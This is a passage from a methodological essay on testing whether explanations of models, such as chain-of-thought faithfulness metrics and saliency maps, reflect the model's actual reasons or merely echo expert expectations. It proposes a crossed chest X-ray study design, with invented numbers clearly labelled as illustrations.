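2. Edit the model to make version A, in which Rihanna is a researcher, and version B, in which she is a lawyer. Both versions should now answer no.
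3. Write an explanation for each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer".
4. Use the metric to score both explanations for version A. The first should get the higher score.
5. Repeat this for many questions and calculate the share that the metric gets right.

Three other tasks follow the same plan. In one, the model counts how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two after an edit that turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture. Another uses analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France", which a model can complete by matching capitals to countries or just cities to countries. The third requires several steps of reasoning.

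The metrics included the four that tamper with a chain of thought, which Sun and colleagues later used as training targets. Two others were simulatability, which is whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answer, and CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation. The table gives the diagnosticity for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order:

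| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Counting | Several steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filler Tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
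| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

Filler Tokens, which replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, was the only metric that did significantly better than chance on every task with both models, by 0.06 to 0.39. Early Answering was well above chance on fact checking but below it on questions that needed several steps. Paraphrasing averaged 0.48 over the eight results, which is no better than guessing. Zaman and Srivastava report that no other metric significantly beat chance on the questions with several steps, although CC-SHAP's 0.66 with Gemma looks high enough to be significant on 200 questions.

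Yes-or-no versions of the metrics did badly here too. With Qwen on fact checking, Filler Tokens had a diagnosticity of 0.50 when it measured only whether the answer changed, and 0.83 when it measured the change in the answer's probability.

The fact-checking results are the study's most useful for separating faithfulness from expert belief. An expert would consider it equally false that Rihanna is a researcher and that she is a lawyer, so a metric that measured only plausibility should be right about half the time. Filler Tokens must therefore have been responding to something besides plausibility.

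### Whether the edit worked

All of this assumes that version A has the new belief and uses it. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether each version predicted the text of its matching explanation better than the text of the other. It did so nearly every time for fact checking, somewhat less often for counting and for questions with several steps, and less than half the time for analogies. In that last task, the model had probably seen too much text about the capital of France for the edit to work.

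The analogy results therefore mean very little. In that task the faithful explanation apparently always says "city" and the unfaithful one always says "capital", so a metric that consistently scores one wording higher will end up far from 0.5 even if it doesn't detect faithfulness. That would explain why CC-SHAP scored 0.32 with one model and 0.94 with the other.

Fact checking has a subtler problem, because the main experiments edited the model by putting the new fact in its prompt. A metric could then succeed by detecting which explanation agrees with the prompt, and simpler ways to compare two texts already exist. Other experiments used MEMIT, which changes the model's weights instead. It improved the edits for analogies and counting, but the rate of successful edits on fact checking dropped by almost 50%. We therefore can't tell whether the metrics, which had done best on fact checking,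 would still do well there if the belief were stored in the weights.

An edit can also do more than intended. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, by Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, introduced the metric based on whether a model's answer changes after the model unlearns a reasoning step. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the procedure with irrelevant knowledge and with shuffled words, and the metric still gave substantial scores. Some answers apparently change because unlearning disturbs the model in general, and researchers would need to subtract this effect before attributing a change to the reasoning step. The same control would be worth adding to causal diagnosticity.

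### Answers that show how the model reached them

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks in which the final answer shows which intermediate steps the model must have taken, so no editing is needed. As a made-up example, suppose a model is asked how many letters are in the name of Australia's capital. If it answers 6, it probably used Sydney, since Canberra has 8. A chain of thought that correctly names Canberra would then be unfaithful. It would also be more plausible than one that names Sydney, so a metric that rewarded sensible reasoning would get this case wrong.

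The label in this example could still be wrong, because the model might have thought of Canberra and miscounted. A label like this is only as certain as the researchers' reasons for ruling out every other way the model could have reached its answer.

The resulting benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 13 tasks and 10 models. Most metrics were close to chance at telling faithful chains from unfaithful ones. They also tended to be biased towards one verdict and did worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains had an AUC of 0.70, and a different metric was best for single steps, with an AUC of 0.59. Neither did well in the other setting, and both required a great deal of compute.

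These figures aren't directly comparable with diagnosticity. Causal diagnosticity compares a metric's scores for two explanations of the same answer, so it doesn't matter if some questions produce higher scores than others. An AUC compares scores for chains from different questions, so a metric whose scores depend heavily on the question will have a low AUC even if it ranks the explanations for each question correctly. Tomsett and colleagues found this kind of dependence in metrics for saliency maps. But an AUC is closer to what an auditor needs, because an auditor usually has one chain of thought and wants to know whether to trust it.

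### Does the model use only the planted cue?

Planted-cue experiments can mislead if the model also has other reasons for its predictions. In a 2020 study led by Adebayo, the background of each photograph always matched the animal, a dog or a bird. The network did well on the background alone, so the researchers counted a map as correct only if it marked the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it also did well on the animal alone, so a map that marked the dog might have been correct. Cutting the dog out of a picture also leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the "background" still contains the dog's outline.

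*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares attributions between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. Zhou and colleagues make a similar objection to it. If the background already determines the label, a network can ignore an object that also predicts it, so a method that gives the object little importance may be right.

The 2022 study has a milder form of the problem. Its check shows that adding the tag is enough to change the network's answer. But on a tagged X-ray of a young child's hand, the bones and the tag indicate the same answer, and the network may use both. The reference map marks only the tag, so a faithful map that also marked the bones would score too low.

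Random labels remove most of this uncertainty, but perhaps not all of it. High accuracy proves that the network uses the watermark, but the bird could still affect the network's confidence. If a different bird lowered the confidence from 0.99 to 0.90, the answer would stay the same, and a faithful map of the confidence should put a little heat on the bird. Some of the 31% of heat that SHAP put outside the region might therefore be accurate. Swapping the birds and leaving the watermarks in place would test this. I expect the birds' influence to account for only part of the shortfall, because the scores varied so much between types of cue.

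### Whether the results carry over to ordinary models

The networks in these experiments, such as a classifier that ignores birds and relies on watermarks, are unlike those people deploy. Ordinary training tends to produce reasons that are much harder to mark out in an image. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, most regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so researchers could not have drawn a box around that cue and measured how much of a heatmap's highlighting fell inside it.

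A method's failure on planted cues is still informative. A large watermark that fully determines the answer should be easier to find than a faint trace left by a scanner, so a method that misses the watermark gives us little reason to trust it to find the trace. This argument is weaker for cues such as a shift in colour, because a method could be bad at detecting those but good at finding tumours.

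Success in these experiments is harder to extend to new cases. SHAP did well with watermarks but not with blurring or noise. The attention pattern in the beer reviews did not reappear even when the same network was retrained on the same data. The Early Answering metric scored 0.84 on one task and 0.44 on another with the same model.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a dry run as a sensible compromise. Before explaining a real model, developers train a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known feature, and check that their method finds it. The two models share an architecture and a type of image, so fewer things can differ between them. BonaFide also brings the test closer to ordinary use, because no one planted the reasons it labels. Its tasks are artificial, however, so a metric that fails on them could in principle do better on everyday questions, though there is no evidence so far that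 any does.

### Cues that experts would also choose

Knowing the model's real reason isn't enough to identify a faithful explanation if experts would have guessed the same reason. For example, researchers could add a realistic cloudy patch to the lungs in half of a set of X-rays, train a network to rely on it, and test two explanation methods. One marks whatever the network used, and the other marks whatever a radiologist would, regardless of what the network used. If both mark the patch 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the test can't tell them apart. If the cue were a metal token in the corner, the first method might still mark it 95% of the time but the second only 2%, for a ratio of 47.5.

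*AttributionLab* (2023) points to confirmation bias in early research that judged saliency maps by whether they matched what people find important. Researchers who plant a cue can know that the network used it, but not whether the saliency map would have changed if the network had used something else.

Experiments that use only cues experts would reject have a different weakness. Tags and watermarks are conspicuous, so a method that marked anything unusual would find them every time, whether or not the network used them. The false alarms in the study by Adebayo and colleagues suggest that this is a real danger, since the maps often resembled a tag-only map when the network was ignoring the tag. To rule out both methods that mark anything unusual and methods that match expert beliefs, researchers have to vary what the network uses separately from what experts expect.

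## A study design that separates faithfulness from expert agreement

Earlier studies have varied either what the model uses or what people expect, but not both. Yang pasted objects into photographs of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The scene network correctly classified 94.0% of the full pictures, 95.5% of pictures without the objects, and 9.8% of pictures with only the objects, which is about chance with ten classes. The two networks use different parts of the same picture, so a faithful map should differ between them.

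González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, varied how far a model departed from people's beliefs. Participants read a question and a passage and predicted the model's answer, and they could not change their prediction after seeing the real answer. One model answered most questions correctly. Another had learned to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Participants predicted 84% of the good model's answers with Integrated Gradients and 79% with plain gradients, but for the odd model they predicted only 58% with Integrated Gradients and 69% with plain gradients. Someone who tested only the good model would have chosen Integrated Gradients, the worse method for auditing the odd one.

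A study that crosses faithfulness with expert agreement can measure the effect of each separately. The design below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

### Two cues and two expectations

Every chest X-ray in the study has a small pattern of coarse or fine dots at each of two sites, site A in the upper left lung and site B in the lower right. Researchers assign each training image's label by coin toss, as Zhou and colleagues did, so that the rest of the image can't predict it. To train an "A network", they put coarse dots at site A on positive images and fine dots there on negative ones, and choose the dots at site B at random. To train a "B network", they swap the roles of the two sites.

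The researchers also toss another coin to choose one of the sites and add a realistic cloudy patch beside it. Radiologists will probably expect the patch to be the evidence for pneumonia. To check, the researchers ask each radiologist to mark the site where they expect the evidence to be, and the software locks the answer before the radiologist sees any explanation.

Next, the researchers check what each network uses. Changing the dots at site A should change an A network's answer at least 95% of the time. Changing the dots at site B, or moving the patch, should do so less than 5% of the time. They discard any network that fails.

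The test images have the same kind of dots at both sites, so the A and B networks give the same answer. If the map for the same X-ray differs between the networks, the method is responding to the model. If the map moves with the patch, the method is responding to what radiologists expect, or perhaps to anything conspicuous. To tell these last two apart, researchers can replace the patch on some images with an equally visible object that radiologists would ignore, such as an electrode.

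A map counts as marking site A if more of its heat falls there than at site B. The sites need to be far apart and larger than one cell of the coarsest map, or a blurry map could cover both.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a method always marks the right site when the network and the radiologists agree. When they differ, it marks the network's site 60% of the time and the radiologists' site 40% of the time.

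| Network uses | Radiologists expect | Method marks A | Share of cases if they agree on 90% | Share of cases in the balanced design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 100% | 45% | 25% |
| A | B | 60% | 5% | 25% |
| B | A | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| B | B | 0% | 45% | 25% |

The match rates follow from the shares:

| | Agree on 90% of cases | Agree on 50% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Map matches the network | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 96% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% |
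| Map matches the radiologists | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 94% | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% |

When the network and the radiologists agree 90% of the time, the method looks both faithful and plausible, but even a method that only copied the radiologists would match the network that often. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that this kind of agreement hides the flaw in plausibility metrics.

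Comparing rows in which the radiologists expect the same site gives the network's effect. Switching from a B network to an A network raises the rate of marking A from 40% to 100% when the radiologists expect A, and from 0% to 60% when they expect B, so the network's effect is 0.6. Switching the radiologists' expectation from B to A raises the rate from 60% to 100% for A networks and from 0% to 40% for B networks, so the radiologists' effect is 0.4. A perfectly faithful method would have a network effect of 1 and a radiologist effect of 0. These values would be reversed for a method that copied the radiologists, and both would be 0 for a method that always marked site A.

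These effects don't depend on how often the network and radiologists agree, so researchers could also estimate them from ordinary cases, but they would need many more. Among 400 balanced cases, 200 are disagreements, and the 95% interval for the radiologists' effect runs from about 0.33 to 0.47. With 90% agreement, only 40 of the 400 are disagreements, and the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.55.

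Both intervals treat the cases as independent, but maps from the same network may share its quirks. For example, the attention pattern in the beer reviews vanished when Zhou and colleagues retrained the network. It would be safer to train perhaps ten networks of each kind and base the intervals on how much the effects vary among them.

### Predictions before data

If the researchers set no thresholds in advance, they could simply call a network effect of 0.6 "moderately faithful". *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four families of interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, against three scientific standards: falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None of the four meets all three standards.

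For this study, the researchers could write down the following rules before running any method:

- The method is faithful in this setting if the whole interval for the network's effect is above 0.8 and the whole interval for the radiologists' effect is below 0.1.
- It echoes expert belief if the whole interval for the radiologists' effect is above 0.1, however large the network's effect is.
- It shows no sign of describing the network if the interval for the network's effect includes zero.
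- Any other result is inconclusive.

The example method echoes expert belief under these rules. The thresholds are a matter of judgment, and a hospital might want stricter ones.

A network with random weights is a null model because it doesn't favor either site. If its maps still move with the patch, the method must be getting that pattern from the image.

Including a case in which an echo is likely would also help check that the design can detect one. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, describe a way to produce such cases. They planted shortcuts in pictures of clothes and trained some networks with a penalty for maps that marked anything outside the object. The penalty raised the share of the maps' heat on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points.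 The maps moved towards what people expect much more clearly than the networks' behaviour did. Training a few networks in the crossed design with a similar penalty, using the radiologists' marks as the target, should raise the radiologists' effect.

### Testing the metrics

Researchers can use the same X-rays to test metrics. For each case in which the network and radiologists differ, the researchers draw three maps by hand, one marking the network's site, one the radiologists' site and one a random place away from both. All three have the same size, smoothness and colours. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a metric scores the first-named map higher, counting ties as half.

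| Metric | Network's site over random | Network's site over radiologists' site | Radiologists' site over random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal faithfulness metric | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Ideal plausibility metric | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Metric X | 95% | 60% | 90% |

Metric X would do very well in a test like Chan and colleagues', which compares explanations with random scores. But it usually gives a map a higher score for marking the radiologists' site, even though the network ignores that site. A faithfulness metric should not do this, so the last column is the most direct test of whether a metric echoes expert beliefs.

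When the network and radiologists agree, the first two maps are identical, so these cases can't show which of the two a metric rewards.

This test is harder than Zaman and Srivastava's test with edited facts, where both explanations were equally implausible. Here the unfaithful map is more plausible, so a metric that measured only plausibility would be wrong every time instead of about half the time.

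Their statistical tests suit this design. A binomial test checks whether a metric picks the faithful explanation more than 50% of the time. McNemar's test compares two metrics on the same cases by counting only those where exactly one metric is right.

### Filling in the matrix

A metric could pass this test and still be useless on real maps, which are rarely as clean as drawn ones. The study therefore also needs evidence that different measures agree when they should. In this version of Campbell and Fiske's matrix, one way of measuring each trait relies on a computer and the other on people:

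| | Scored by computer | Scored by people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | Swap score: how far the network's confidence falls when the marked region is replaced with the same region from an X-ray with the other label | Prediction score: how well people who see the map predict the network's answers on altered X-rays |
| Plausibility | Overlap with the site that radiologists marked beforehand | Ratings of how convincing the map is |

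The two faithfulness metrics depend on different assumptions. The swap score can be wrong if the altered image looks strange to the network, and the prediction score can be wrong if people misread the map or ignore it. Each network relies on a single site, so we still expect the two scores to agree.

Different people should provide the marks, the ratings and the predictions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), the same 166 participants judged explanations on six scales of quality. Each scale was internally consistent, but many were so highly correlated with each other that they failed the usual checks of discriminant validity. Similarly, if one group of radiologists provides both the marks and the ratings, some of the agreement between the marks and ratings may come from using the same people rather than from plausibility.

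The researchers compute the correlations over many maps, some drawn by hand and some from real methods. Here are three patterns they might find:

| Pair of measures | Valid measures | Method variance | Echo of expert belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap score, prediction score | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Overlap, ratings | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Swap score, overlap (both by computer) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
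| Prediction score, ratings (both by people) | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Swap score, ratings | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Prediction score, overlap | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The first two rows test convergent validity, and their values in the "valid" column are much higher than the rest. The swap score has a reliability of 0.90 and the prediction score 0.70, so the highest correlation we could expect between them is √(0.90 × 0.70), or about 0.79. A correlation of 0.60 is therefore quite good.

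In the "method variance" column, scores agree mainly when they come from the same kind of procedure. The "echo" column is easier to misread because the faithfulness metrics agree with each other as well as valid ones do. But they also agree with the plausibility measures, even when the procedures differ.

A statistic that Desai and colleagues used for benchmarks can summarize this. For each faithfulness metric, it equals the average absolute correlation with the plausibility measures minus the correlation with the other faithfulness metric. For the swap score, it is (0.10 + 0.05)/2 − 0.60, or about −0.53, in the "valid" column, and (0.62 + 0.58)/2 − 0.60 = 0 in the "echo" column. A value clearly above zero would mean that the metric fits plausibility better than faithfulness.

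This design requires balanced cases, with the network and radiologists agreeing on half of them. Suppose every map marks one of the two sites, and marks each equally often. If the network and radiologists instead agree on 90% of cases, a perfect faithfulness metric and a perfect plausibility metric will score maps the same way 90% of the time and opposite ways 10% of the time, for a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Researchers would wrongly conclude that both metrics had failed. In the balanced design, the correlation is 0 because the metrics match on only half the cases.

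### A formal test of discriminant validity

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a significance test that might replace judgments about which correlations are low enough. The test is for algorithms that are meant to predict one outcome but might be predicting another. For instance, a law school's algorithm should predict grades and not race.

The test starts by assuming failure:

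H₀: average loss for the rival outcome ≤ average loss for the intended outcome

Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. With log loss, it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the algorithm gave to what actually happened. The steps are:

1. On separate data, fit a curve for each outcome that turns the algorithm's scores into probabilities.
2. For each person in the test data, subtract the loss for the intended outcome from the loss for the rival.
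3. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the positive ranks with the negative ones, to see whether the differences tend to be positive.

A significant result is evidence that the algorithm predicts the intended outcome better than the rival. A nonsignificant result is inconclusive, since the algorithm may have failed or the sample may have been too small. When there are several intended outcomes, the test ranks all the losses for each person and checks whether the rival's loss tends to rank last. Researchers use stricter thresholds when they run several tests. In one of Coston's examples, a criminal risk score had a p-value of 0.0255 for race, just above the limit of 0.025.

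On law school data, a simple model trained to predict first-year grades passed the test for gender but failed it for race. Of four outcomes (race, first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam), race had the lowest loss for 91% of people. A version designed to hide race also failed, even though its correlation with race was only 0.10, lower than its correlation with any of the three intended outcomes.

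These failures are less clear because the test is sensitive to how common each outcome is. About 93% of the people in the data were white, so an uninformative score could be calibrated to give everyone a 93% probability of being white, and its average loss would be 0.25. For an outcome that splits evenly, such as above-median grades, the same uninformative score would have a loss of 0.69. Fitting separate curves doesn't remove this difference.

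In Coston's check on family income, the model had a lower loss for income than for grades on 92% of people, even though it hardly predicted whether a family was in the top income category (its AUC was 0.54, against 0.65 for grades). We would expect the same result from a useless score, because only about 8% of people were in the top category. The concern about race has better support because the model's AUC for race was 0.89, and AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is.

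We can apply the test to explanations by treating a map as a prediction. The intended outcome is "the network uses site A" and the rival outcome is "radiologists expect site A". Each is true half the time in the balanced design, so the problem with unequal outcomes disappears.

But the test is too lenient for this purpose. The example method matches the network 80% of the time and the radiologists 70% of the time, which gives average losses of 0.50 and 0.61. It would pass easily with 400 cases, even though it follows the radiologists in 40% of disagreements. Coston describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient.

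Cases in which the network and radiologists agree cause another problem. In these cases, the two losses differ only because the fitted curves differ slightly, but the Wilcoxon test still counts each small difference as evidence. Suppose 90% of cases were agreements and a method marked each site in exactly half of the disagreements. The method would pass about half the time, depending on which way chance had tilted the curves.

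It is simpler to drop the agreements and use a binomial test on the rest. The logic of Coston's approach still applies: the study assumes that the method fails until the data show otherwise, and treats a non-significant result as no result.

### Cost, and experts who disagree

The design needs about 20 small networks, a few hundred X-rays and several radiologists. The radiologists are probably the most expensive part, but they mark each X-ray only once, and researchers can reuse the marks and the networks for every method and metric they test later. Yang recommends this sort of experiment as a cheap check before studies with people. Researchers could likewise wait to collect ratings and predictions until the cheaper tests give promising results.

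Experts will sometimes disagree about where the evidence should be, which is partly an advantage in this design. If one radiologist expects site A and another expects site B on the same X-ray, the researchers can show both the same map. Any consistent difference in their ratings must come from the radiologists, because the image, network and map are identical.

To estimate the effects in the main analysis, the researchers can use only the X-rays on which at least four out of five radiologists expect the same site. If very few X-rays meet this standard, the radiologists may not share a belief that a method's explanations could match.

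### Models that use both cues

A network trained on one cue may still use others, and one trained on a mixture may not rely on them equally. Yang tried to create ten levels of reliance on dogs by pasting them into all the pictures of one scene class, then two, and so on up to ten. The fewer the classes with dogs, the more useful a dog should be for recognizing the scene. But the networks fell into two groups. On bamboo forests, which always had a dog in training, removing the dog reduced accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when one to six classes had dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did.

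Dembinsky and colleagues found something similar when they varied how often a shortcut matched the label, then tested each network on images with only the object and images with only the shortcut. When the shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, ordinary networks relied mainly on the square, even if it matched the label just half the time. When the shortcut was a background or colour cast, how much they relied on it depended much more on how often it matched.

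So researchers should measure reliance after training. In the dots study, they could define w as the effect of changing the dots at site A, divided by the sum of the separate effects at the two sites. A value of 1 means that the network uses only A, and 0 means that it uses only B. If e is the share of radiologists who expect site A, they can then fit

share of heat at A = a + b × w + c × e

where the heat is the total at the two sites. For a faithful method, b should be near 1 and c near 0. With only the values 0 and 1 for w and e, b and c are the two effects from the balanced design.

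The formula assumes that the two cues contribute separately. If either cue is enough on its own, as with "superb" and "moving" in the film review, changing one at a time has no effect and w is undefined. The researchers should also change both together. If that has a much larger effect than the two separate changes combined, they should analyze the network separately. The prediction for that analysis depends on whether the explanation is supposed to show what was sufficient or what was necessary.

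### When nothing can be planted

Researchers often can't retrain the model they care about, and a hidden cue in a deployed model may be nothing like a pattern of dots. A weaker design looks for natural cases in which the model departs from expert belief:

1. Experts mark the evidence they expect in each case.
2. Researchers change that evidence and see whether the output changes. They also change other features, such as text labels or borders.
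3. They select the cases in which the output depends on something other than the expected evidence, and match each with a similar case in which the model does use the expected evidence.
4. They run the explanation method on both groups and count how often it identifies the feature that changed the output.

DeGrave and colleagues did something like step 2 when they swapped the laterality markers on X-rays.

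For language models, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a way to find promising cases. It compares pairs of inputs that differ in some features and checks whether the model's explanation for one helps five other language models predict its answer to the other. When all five predict wrongly, it counts the explanation as highly misleading. It then calculates, for each feature, a relative risk:

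RR = P(highly misleading | feature changed) / P(highly misleading | feature unchanged)

If explanations were highly misleading in 12% of pairs where a person's gender changed and 4% of pairs where it didn't, the relative risk would be 3. Gender would then be a good candidate for a reason the explanations leave out, but this would not prove that gender caused the answers, because other features may have changed at the same time.

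The intervention that selects the cases must also differ from the metric being tested. If researchers choose cases by deleting words and then test a metric that deletes words, the metric will look good even if deletion gives misleading results. Interventions inside the model may switch on the unused pathways that Lin and Liu warn about. Keeping only the cases where two different interventions agree would help, but these are likely to be the clearest cases, and a method may do worse on the others.

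Mistakes in selection also make methods look more like an echo of expert belief than they are. Suppose that in 20% of the selected cases, the model was actually using the experts' evidence. A perfectly faithful method would mark that evidence, but the researchers would count it as an error, so the method would score 80% instead of 100%. The method that marks the model's cue in 60% of real disagreements would score 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Sun and colleagues note that no gold-standard metric exists when the model's real reasoning is unknown, so the researchers couldn't measure the selection error rate directly. They could estimate it by running the same selection procedure on networks with planted cues, if they had reason to think the procedure made similar mistakes on those networks and on the model being studied.
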